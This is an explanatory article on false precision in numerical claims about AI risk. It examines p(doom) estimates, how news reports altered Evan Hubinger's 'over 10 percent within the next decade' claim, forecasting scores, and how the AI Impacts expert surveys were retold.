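# Auditing numbers and false precision in arguments about AI risk

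## What a number in an argument about AI risk can mean

People often use numbers to argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They give the probability that AI will kill everyone, the year in which machines will outdo people at most jobs, a score for how risky an AI model is, or the amount of computing power above which a developer is subject to regulation. Some of these figures are based on a count or a tested model. Others are guesses, but they look the same in print. False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence or method behind it allows.

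The best known of these figures is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), the term became prominent in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI. A new wave of press coverage came in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 percent. Harford (2026) quotes the post in *The problem with P(doom)*. An explainer from the same week, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, listed estimates of 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel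 laureate and neural-network pioneer, whose own range is 10 to 20 percent. Hinton told CNN that people who give such estimates are making "a wild guess" and reporting "their gut feeling".

The numbers 20 and 99.99 can appear in one list even though the speakers who gave them are estimating different things. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Axios noted, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Neither number is a measurement, but readers who see them together will tend to take them for rival measurements of the same thing.

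### Five kinds of number

A measured quantity comes from counting or from an instrument. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute recommends Graunt as an example to follow because anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. His figure has a unit, a place, a period and a procedure. The closest equivalent in AI is a test result such as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. A time horizon of two hours means little without the success rate, since a system that completes two-hour tasks half the time may complete only much shorter ones 90% of the time.

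A model output is the result of a calculation, and a reader can make sense of it only alongside the inputs and assumptions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers extinction by AI, and nothing milder, and supposes that mathematicians could reduce its probability by 0.1 percent. The expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Gowers doesn't state whether the reduction is absolute or relative, but the result is 0.001 times a world population of about 8.3 billion, so it has to be 0.1 percentage points off the total risk. A 0.1 percent cut in a risk of 10 percent would save about 830,000 expected lives, a tenth as many.

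Every p(doom) is a credence, which is somebody's degree of belief. It has a definite meaning only when stated with an event, a period and any conditions, such as whether governments slow development down, and people tend to leave these out when they repeat the number. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the chance of "societal collapse". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, and TechSpot described it in 2025 as the chance that AI takes control away from humans. The period can also change. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later gives it as "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four.

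A composite index, such as a university ranking, is a single score made by weighting and combining several measurements. The reader needs to know which measurements it includes, their scales and above all their weights, because changing the weights alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A scores 90 for hacking skill and 10 for persuasion, while system B scores 60 and 50. With equal weights, B looks riskier, at 55 to A's 50. If hacking gets 70 percent of the weight, A looks riskier, at 66 to B's 57.

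A number can also be a threshold, which triggers a rule, a label or an action when it is crossed. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, treats risk assessment partly as a way to find out whether a risk has crossed a threshold that demands a specific response. A threshold is a decision, so it can be well or badly placed but not true or false. Whoever sets one has to specify the quantity, how to measure it and what happens when a system exceeds it.

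### Frequency and degree of belief

Two of the several philosophical accounts of probability matter most here. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens when the situation repeats many times. For example, the probability that a coin lands heads is about one half because about half of tosses land heads. This reading requires a reference class, a set of past cases to estimate from, and extinction by AI has none.

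A correct rate may not be a probability. The statistician Philip Stark illustrates this with a group of 100 people. If we were told that one of them will die next year, most of us would say that each has a 1 percent chance of dying. But if we were told that one of them is named Philip, nobody would say that each has a 1 percent chance of being named Philip, even though the rate is the same. The 1 percent is a real chance of death if someone draws lots to pick who dies, but not if the rule is that the tallest person dies.

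On the other reading, a probability is a credence. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic definition, from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in terms of bets. Your credence in an event is p if p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Rational credences also have to fit together. Somebody who pays 0.30 for a ticket on "AI causes extinction by 2100" and 0.80 for a ticket on "it does not" has spent 1.10 on a pair that will pay exactly 1, and so loses 0.10 whatever happens. Coherence forbids that, but it permits 0.01 with 0.99 and equally 0.95 with 0.05. (The definition also strains in this particular case, since nobody would be around to collect on the first ticket.)

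Does this make a credence worthless as a statement about the world? The statistician David Spiegelhalter thinks almost all probabilities are judgements, even those in weather forecasts. As he explains in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, you can measure the temperature or the rainfall and compare it with the forecast, but you can't measure the true probability of rain. He concludes that probability probably doesn't exist outside the quantum world, though it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects to the "as if", arguing that De Finetti denied only that probability is an objective property of things, as mass is, and that coherent degrees of belief are real.

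Calling a number subjective is a weak objection to it. Scribner reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's 10 percent was "not grounded on science". Hinton more or less agrees. But a forecaster's 70 percent chance of rain is also a judgement, and people still use it to make plans.

A better objection, from Cosmos Institute, is that two people with coherent credences of 50 and 95 percent have no principled way to settle which of them is right. One reply draws on the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that we can ask how probable a hypothesis is on the present evidence, whatever anyone believes. The two people could then at least argue about the evidence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Williamson declines to give an operational definition of such probabilities, and that some philosophers doubt they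 exist.

### Keeping score

A rain forecaster's probabilities can be checked against a record. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance. Cosmos Institute accepts that "superforecasters", people with unusually good results on questions about politics and world events, are calibrated in this sense. When they put 17 percent on hundreds of things, roughly 17 percent of those things happen. The essay is right that calibration is a property of all a forecaster's estimates taken together and can't be judged from any single one.

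Calibration alone is a low bar, so researchers also use scoring rules, formulas that grade forecasts once the outcomes are known. Write p for the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is (p − o)². The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually occurred. In both, lower is better, and the grade is an average over many forecasts. Take ten events, two of which happen, and three forecasters:

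| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% to all ten | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| B | 1% to all ten | 0.196 | 0.929 |
| C | 90% to the two that happened, 5% to the other eight | 0.004 | 0.062 |

A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which events will happen. C could tell them apart, so it does better on both scores. B's overconfidence makes its Brier score only slightly worse than A's but nearly doubles its logarithmic score, because each of the two surprises adds 4.6 to B's total and only 1.6 to A's. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, which is a reason to be wary of the 0 percent that Cosmos Institute attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen.

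Both rules are "proper", meaning that they reward honesty. If you believe an event has probability q and report p, your expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Reporting a higher number to sound alarmed, or a lower one to sound sensible, makes your expected score worse.

Scoring forecasts helps little with a single event such as human extinction, which would also leave nobody to do the scoring. If humanity is still here in 2036, someone who put the chance of extinction by then at 1 percent will have a Brier score of 0.0001 and someone who said 10 percent will have 0.01, but that gap can't show which of them judged the danger better.

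### Rabbits and hats

Stark uses "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number, then concluding that it must be meaningful, down to the last digit, because it is a number. Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent is open to this mistake. It implies that someone can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival from a 1 in 1,000 chance, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could do that. Shendruk writes that to the public a 10 percent figure "sounds scientific" and adds authority to a wild claim. That seems a fair account of how such numbers are received, but not of everyone who offers one. Someone who calls their estimate a gut feeling is honestly reporting a state of mind. The estimate becomes misleading when a headline or spreadsheet presents it as a measurement.

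Stark's second warning concerns what he calls a Type III error, which is answering the wrong question. (Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error.) His best example is a study of how many birds the turbines killed at the Altamont Pass wind farm in California, which the farm's managers hired a consultant to carry out. The consultant's model in effect had each approaching bird toss a biased coin to decide whether it hit the blades. At a given turbine, the coin was the same for every bird, whatever its species and the weather. The consultant then worked on estimating the coefficients that set the coin's bias, which replaced the question of how many birds died with a question about the model.

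People can make the same substitution when they assess AI risk. Whether a system could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack is hard to answer, so they may report its score on a hacking test instead. Even an accurate score may not show how much the system would help a real attacker. Song and colleagues use the word validity for how well a tool measures what it claims to measure, and they warn that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world.

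The third idea is what Stark calls the rabbit theorem, which he credits to the statistician David Freedman: you can't pull a rabbit from a hat unless somebody has put one in. If great earthquakes have struck a region about once a century, hazard analysts will commonly turn this into a 1 percent chance per year. The record contains only a rate, so the probability must come from an assumption that earthquakes arrive at random and at a steady pace (in fact they cluster). Similarly, a programmer may simulate a million possible futures, but the spread of the results follows from the distributions the programmer chose for the inputs. Gowers' figure of eight million lives depends on a probability of 0.1, which he openly assumed.

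### What words hide

Replacing the numbers with a phrase like "a serious risk" can also mislead. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to appraise a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba. They put the chance of success at 30 percent, but the report that reached Kennedy described this as "a fair chance", as Scientific American recounts. The Bay of Pigs landing went ahead and failed. British intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale, on which "likely" should mean a 55 to 75 percent chance.

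Two people who both call AI a serious risk may have probabilities of 1 percent and 40 percent in mind without realizing they disagree. No one can later judge how accurate either of them was. The psychologist Philip Tetlock saw this problem in expert forecasting generally, where a warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis is too vague to score. According to Harford, Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline.

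Hinton's defence of the 10 percent figure treats it partly as an estimate and partly as a way of saying that the risk is serious. Constantin reports that Hinton told the Guardian he was pointing to a serious risk and wasn't predicting anything specific, and added that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. He is right about the bus, and this is a good reason to take rough figures seriously, because a decision often needs only the order of magnitude. But people board buses every day at some far smaller risk of a crash. The comparison works only if 10 percent is roughly right, so the figure is more than a way of saying "serious" and needs the same scrutiny as any other number.

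### Three questions

The first is whether the variables are defined. Hubinger's post defines them fairly well, giving an event (AI kills all humans) and a period (a decade). The second is whether the person, method or model has a record of accuracy. This applies to optimists too. According to Scribner, Huang says the "track record is horrible" for those who predict doom, and that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. To support these claims, someone would have to list the predictions with their dates and score them, including the ones that were right.

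The third question is what would show the number to be wrong. If Graunt had doubled his estimate of child deaths, people could have found the error by checking the parish registers. Cosmos Institute judges whether a probability is useful solely by whether something could show it to be wrong. This test seems hard to apply to extinction, because only extinction itself would directly refute a low estimate. One possible way around this is the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that Harford describes. In it, AI forecasters estimate the probabilities of AI-caused disasters of increasing severity, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can observe whether the less severe disasters happen, and the results might reveal something about the forecasts for the more severe ones.

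## Single probabilities of catastrophe

In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, each disaster has a stated size, such as a thousand deaths. Most people who give a p(doom) offer only a percentage, which could mean many different things. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several. Someone might mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200. They might also mean the chance that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, or of superintelligence, which would far exceed them. According to a footnote, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the future.

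### Event, period and condition

Even the events counted as catastrophe differ a good deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes. In extinction, no living humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have permanently lost any real influence over the future.

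These outcomes can overlap, so their probabilities don't simply add up. Suppose someone gives them 2, 3 and 10 percent. The chance of at least one is between 10 percent, if the two less likely outcomes happen only when the most likely one does, and 15 percent, if no two can happen together. Depending on which outcomes count as doom, that person could honestly report a p(doom) as low as 2 percent or as high as 15. Extinction is also the hardest of the three to argue for. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, human populations are scattered and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why nobody survives.

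A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes two people whose estimates differ only because they mean different events by "doom". Alice gives a p(doom) of 90 percent, thinking of disempowerment, and Bob gives 5 percent, thinking of extinction. Both consider disempowerment very likely, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice concludes that Bob puts disempowerment at 5 percent, when he puts it at 95 percent and accepts it as a trade-off for building AI. They actually disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable, but they never discuss it.

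Converting a probability of catastrophe from one period to another requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the risk stays at 10 percent per decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35, so the risk per century is about 65 percent. But if most of the danger lies in building superintelligence for the first time, the risk could fall afterwards. If it starts at 10 percent and halves every decade, the total for the century is about 19 percent. Someone who says "10 percent in the next decade" could believe either of these, or something else.

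Conditions make as much difference. Write S for the event that someone builds superintelligence within the period, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe | S) + P(not S) × P(catastrophe | not S)

If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving, and the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent if it arrives and zero if it doesn't, then the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Two people who put the risk at 50 percent and 25 percent may therefore agree on all of these probabilities, because the first is giving the risk if superintelligence arrives and the second is giving the overall risk.

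A single probability of catastrophe averages over the policies governments might choose. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 20 percent if governments carry on as now and 2 percent if they agree to slow AI development, and puts the chance of an agreement at 30 percent. The expert's overall figure is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 2, or 14.6 percent. A minister deciding whether to support a slowdown needs the separate estimates of 20 and 2 percent, and can't recover them from the overall figure.

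*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview with Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. He gives a 1 in 3 chance that within a year, without any slowdown, we could have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. This short estimate includes a period, a condition and an event. The event is only that such a system exists, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the estimate for a 1 in 3 chance that the government falls.

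### Hubinger's 10 percent

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger replied to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is, to make it reliably do what people intend. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes a follow-up post in which Hubinger described the risk from present models as low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.

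The claim specifies an event, a period and a lower bound, but no upper bound. Hubinger presented it as a personal view and stated no assumption about policy. The follow-up explains where he thinks the danger comes from, but "over 10 percent within the next decade" already allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time, so it isn't the risk *given* superintelligence. He didn't say how likely he thinks superintelligence is by 2036. If he gives it an 80 percent chance, and other routes to extinction by AI are negligible, his estimate of the risk given superintelligence is over 12.5 percent. With a 40 percent chance, it is over 25 percent.

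Journalists kept the event and mostly kept the number, but each report omitted or changed a different detail. The Fox Business headline includes the event, the lower bound and the decade, but only the article mentions superintelligence. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives no timeframe, so it could mean at any time. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned the lower bound into a point estimate. Her opening sentence also added "without proper safeguards", a condition that appears in neither of Hubinger's posts. This condition weakens the claim, because a 10 percent risk without safeguards is compatible with a much smaller overall risk.

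A subtler change appears in a BBC report that Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted. It gives Hubinger's view as a greater than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans". Read literally, this is the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which differs from the chance that it does so. The "could" comes from Hubinger's first sentence, which contains no number. The CBS headline also attaches the number to "could".

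Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) misreports the period most. It opens with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only Coxon gave that deadline. Hubinger had said the next decade, and the third researcher, Samuel Marks, had written of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. Shendruk's "by 2030" is the same mistake, and it roughly doubles the claim. At a constant rate, 10 percent over ten years implies only about 4.4 percent by the end of 2030, while 10 percent by the end of 2030 implies about 22 percent over ten years.

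NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* summarised the follow-up post and pointed out that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) left the post out and listed Hubinger's figure near Dario Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a much more loosely defined event. The follow-up was probably the most useful thing Hubinger wrote for readers wondering whether the chatbots they use might kill them.

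The same article suggests that inside a lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, insiders and the public use the same number for different purposes. But uncertainty alone gives no particular reason to choose 10 percent over 2 or 40, and "over 10 percent" rules out 2.

### Nines and asteroids

News reports differ on Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability that AI will end humanity. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?*, which covers his appearance on Fridman's podcast, gives 99.9 percent. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives 99.999999 percent, as does Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity*, which traces the estimate to an interview with Business Insider. The two figures differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but humanity's implied chance of survival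 drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million.

Odds show such differences better than percentages do. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 50 percent is 1 to 1 and 10 percent is 1 to 9. Evidence multiplies the odds by a factor equal to the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The table gives the total factor needed to reach each extreme figure from 50 percent and from 10 percent.

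| Probability of catastrophe | Odds | Factor needed from 50% | Factor needed from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 999 in favour | 8,991 in favour |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 9,999 in favour | 89,991 in favour |
| 99.999999% | 99,999,999 to 1 | about 100 million in favour | about 900 million in favour |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 9,999 against | 1,111 against |
| 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | 999,999 against | 111,111 against |

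For comparison, a positive result from a medical test that detects 99 percent of cases and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people multiplies the odds of disease by 99. Two positive results with independent errors multiply the odds by 9,801, which raises even odds to almost 99.99 percent. Nobody has even one test for AI catastrophe with known error rates. Someone could reply that they started from a probability other than 10 or 50 percent, but they would then have to defend that starting point.

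In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, the interviewer asked Yampolskiy about a p(doom) of 99.99 percent within the next hundred years. He answered, "Keep adding nines." He explained that he kept meeting people who had their own p(doom) for reasons independent of his, and each time another nine had to be added. He may have been half joking, but the reasoning works if each new reason would by itself leave only a 1 in 10 chance of survival and the reasons are independent.

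The estimates probably aren't independent, because people who discuss AI risk read and listen to one another. TechRadar quotes Elon Musk putting the risk at "about 10% or 20%" while saying that he probably agreed with Hinton, so their two entries in the usual lists partly reflect one opinion. The reasons for expecting catastrophe also share the assumption that someone builds superintelligence. If there is a 1 percent chance that nobody builds it this century, and AI is otherwise harmless, the total risk can't exceed 99 percent, however many reasons there are to expect superintelligence to be deadly. Yampolskiy himself wants development to stop, which makes little sense if stopping has no chance. His figure is easier to defend as the risk if people do build superintelligence, though the table applies even then.

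Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and the founder of AMI Labs, is at the other end. According to Axios, he says that any guess is a wild one but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". How low a risk that implies depends on the risk of nuclear war. At 1 percent a year, nuclear war has a 63 percent chance of happening within a century, and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for AI would count as a lot less likely. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance per century is about 9.5 percent, which is below Hinton's range.

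Lists of p(doom) figures also often put LeCun below 0.01 percent, with the remark that an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. The impact that killed off the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago. If such impacts happen about once in 100 million years, the chance of one in a given century is one in a million, or 0.0001 percent, a hundredth of 0.01 percent. The asteroid comparison is therefore the stronger claim, and someone starting from 10 percent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 111,000 to reach it. Geologists can estimate the rate of impacts from craters, but there is no such record for superintelligence, so comparing the two may make a guess look like a measured rate.

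### The case against trading numbers

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike p(doom) as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and gloomiest writers on the subject, posted a thread against it, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces in full. He gives five reasons:

1. A useful estimate of doom is conditional on what people do.
2. People with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen.
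3. The numbers are rough log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and forcing intuitions into that form may do violence to one's own mind.
4. Most people have never had the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to give a meaningful answer.
5. Socially, the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which doesn't help anyone think about the underlying questions without pressure.

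The minister's problem above is an example of the first reason. To illustrate the second, suppose two people both say 25 percent. One is certain that superintelligence will be built and thinks it has a 1 in 4 chance of killing everyone. The other thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that it will be built and is certain that it would kill everyone. The first person has good reason to fund research on making superintelligence safe, while the second would think that research useless and try to prevent superintelligence from being built.

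I find no comparable support for the third reason in the thread. A commenter under the post asks for a longer defence of it and points out that numbers add clarity and let you check one belief against another.

The fourth is true of most people, but training can fix it. *Stop talking about p(doom)* supports the fifth, noting that the term has become associated with one subculture and that opponents easily dismiss the figure as made up. The post recommends telling a general audience only that AI is risky, which brings back the vagueness of "a fair chance".

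Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, refuses for another reason. He told an interviewer that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that routinely pressing people for quick estimates makes the figures seem more important than they are.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. This would reveal more about how they expect things to go, but commenters found the question ambiguous. One asked whose policy it was, since a treaty and a national regulation are different things. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent. An answer therefore has to include a probability, which is what Yudkowsky was trying to avoid.

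The best defence of p(doom) is that even a very vague estimate can distinguish people who think the risk is 0.1 percent from people who think it is 50 percent. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90 percent and Ball's was below 0.1 percent. Their odds differed by a factor of about 9,000, which explains much of why they wanted different policies.

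This defence seems right to me only in part.

Alice and Bob expect much the same future, but their odds differ by a factor of 171, so even a large gap can come from different definitions. A few extra words naming the event and the period remove most of that problem.

### How many digits

In another exchange under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, one commenter argued that these guesses are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, so almost any p(doom) means "somewhere between 0 and 100 percent". Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds. For a guess of 10 percent, that gives a range of roughly 1 to 50 percent, which is wide but excludes both LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's. If the guess is accurate to within a factor of three, the range is about 4 to 25 percent.

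The odds at 12 percent are only about 1.2 times the odds at 10 percent. Someone who says 12 percent rather than 10 implies that they can weigh evidence that finely. No one has shown grounds for giving p(doom) to more than one significant figure, and a range is better, as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* also recommends. Anyone who gives a figure like 99.99 percent needs to justify the number of nines.

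In other fields, more precise probabilities have been useful. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts into categories that match common verbal expressions, including those that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals, and this didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule.

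The Brier score explains why this counts as evidence. If the right probability is q and a forecaster reports r, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (q − r)², so the second term is the penalty for rounding. On the American scale, "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent. Replacing a well-founded 21 percent with the midpoint, 32.5, adds about 0.013 to the expected score. If the forecasters' finer distinctions had been noise, removing them would not have worsened their scores on average.

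The result may not carry over to AI catastrophe. The tournament's questions had fixed wording and deadlines, and forecasters could learn from the outcomes. Many concerned elections, conflicts and other events with precedents. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction, and critics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting more ordinary events transfers to forecasting extinction.

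The scores would also be slow to reveal errors in the low estimates that many optimists give. If the right probability is 1 percent and someone says 0.1 percent, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.000081, so it would take a very large number of resolved questions to notice the error, even though the risk is ten times what they said. The study is a good reason to prefer "about 10 percent by 2036" to "a serious risk" if the forecaster has some relevant knowledge, but it doesn't support choosing 12 percent over 10.

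## Survey figures and how they are retold

A survey looks more solid than one person's p(doom) because it comes with a sample size, a median and a response rate. One of the most repeated survey claims in arguments about AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. In the survey behind this claim, about half of the people who answered one question gave 10 percent or more, but only 162 people answered it, and the question covered more than extinction.

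### Where the half comes from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey between June and August 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group started from everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and randomly split them between its own survey and another team's. It contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 percent.

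Three of the questions concerned extinction. In the broadest, respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for this outcome was 5 percent. About 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave it zero.

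The organisers also asked random subsets of respondents one of two more direct questions. The general question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control question was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. Neither had a deadline. The general question got 149 answers with a median of 5 percent, and the control question got 162 answers with a median of 10 percent.

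Of these two questions, only the control question fits the claim about half of researchers. Its median of 10 percent means that at least 81 of the 162 people said 10 percent or more. The general question had a median of 5 percent, so fewer than half said 10 percent or more.

### How the claim grew

The claim spread widely in 2023. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology coverage, traced part of its path in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. In a talk called "The AI Dilemma", Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin attributed the claim to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers". This confuses the number of people who took the survey with the number who answered the question, and turns about 81 people into 350. Harris also posted a picture of a crashed airplane with the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES", which left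 out both "at least" and the possibility that people survive but lose power. Tegmark, in his Time essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, attributed the claim to half of AI researchers and described the outcome as human extinction.

The organisers' announcement of the results, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, also compressed the two medians into a single label, "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%".

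Weiss-Blatt calls the claim false and objects that 81 people can't represent a field of hundreds of thousands. She is right about the retelling, but the small sample is the lesser problem. If the 162 people were a random sample of the field, a result of one half would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The 48 percent who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome come from a larger group of 559. "Nearly half" therefore fairly describes the respondents, who may not resemble the field, provided the writer refers to an "extremely bad outcome" and states the assumption that HLMI arrives.

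### The larger survey

The organisers repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses (15 percent). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both surveys. The 2023 version had a third extinction question, which repeated the general one but added "within the next 100 years". Each respondent got the question about outcomes and, at random, one of the three about extinction.

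| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control question | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| General question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On the general question, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, the five answers 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent also have a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) went back to the survey's raw data and found that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

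A writer can support almost any message with accurate statements drawn from this table. To reassure readers, the writer can say that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, or that most gave less than 10 percent on the general question. To alarm them, the writer can say that the average is about one in six, as in Russian roulette, or that a majority gave at least 10 percent, which is true of the control question. The trend also depends on the measure chosen. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least 10 percent to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent, while the mean on the general question rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent.

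The median and the mean are both valid averages, but they measure different things. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and it would stay the same if everyone above it gave a higher answer. The mean gives every answer equal weight, so a few people who say 90 percent can move it a lot. Neither shows how far apart the answers were, so readers need the spread along with at least one of them.

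Many retellings also get the statistics wrong. IFLScience called the 5 percent median a mean. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median as a joint claim by the leading scientists, and described AI becoming uncontrollable, although the question about control had a median of 10 percent. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against misreading the figure to mean that about 5 percent of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), itself a survey of experts, reports that roughly 40 percent saw a chance above 10 percent of "catastrophic outcomes", a looser event than extinction or disempowerment.

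The switch from "at least 10 percent" to "more than 10 percent" began with the organisers. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that up to 51.4 percent of respondents estimated a greater than 10 percent chance, but their chart counts everyone who gave 10 percent or higher. The chart must be right, because if 51.4 percent had answered more than 10, the median of the control question would be above 10, and it is not. The difference matters because people like round numbers, so many respondents probably answered exactly 10.

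### Asking the same thing in two ways

Survey organisers can test how much a figure depends on the question's wording by asking for the same quantity in two ways. They assign respondents to the two versions at random, so that the groups should hold similar views, and compare the results. A large gap means that at least one version measures respondents' beliefs poorly.

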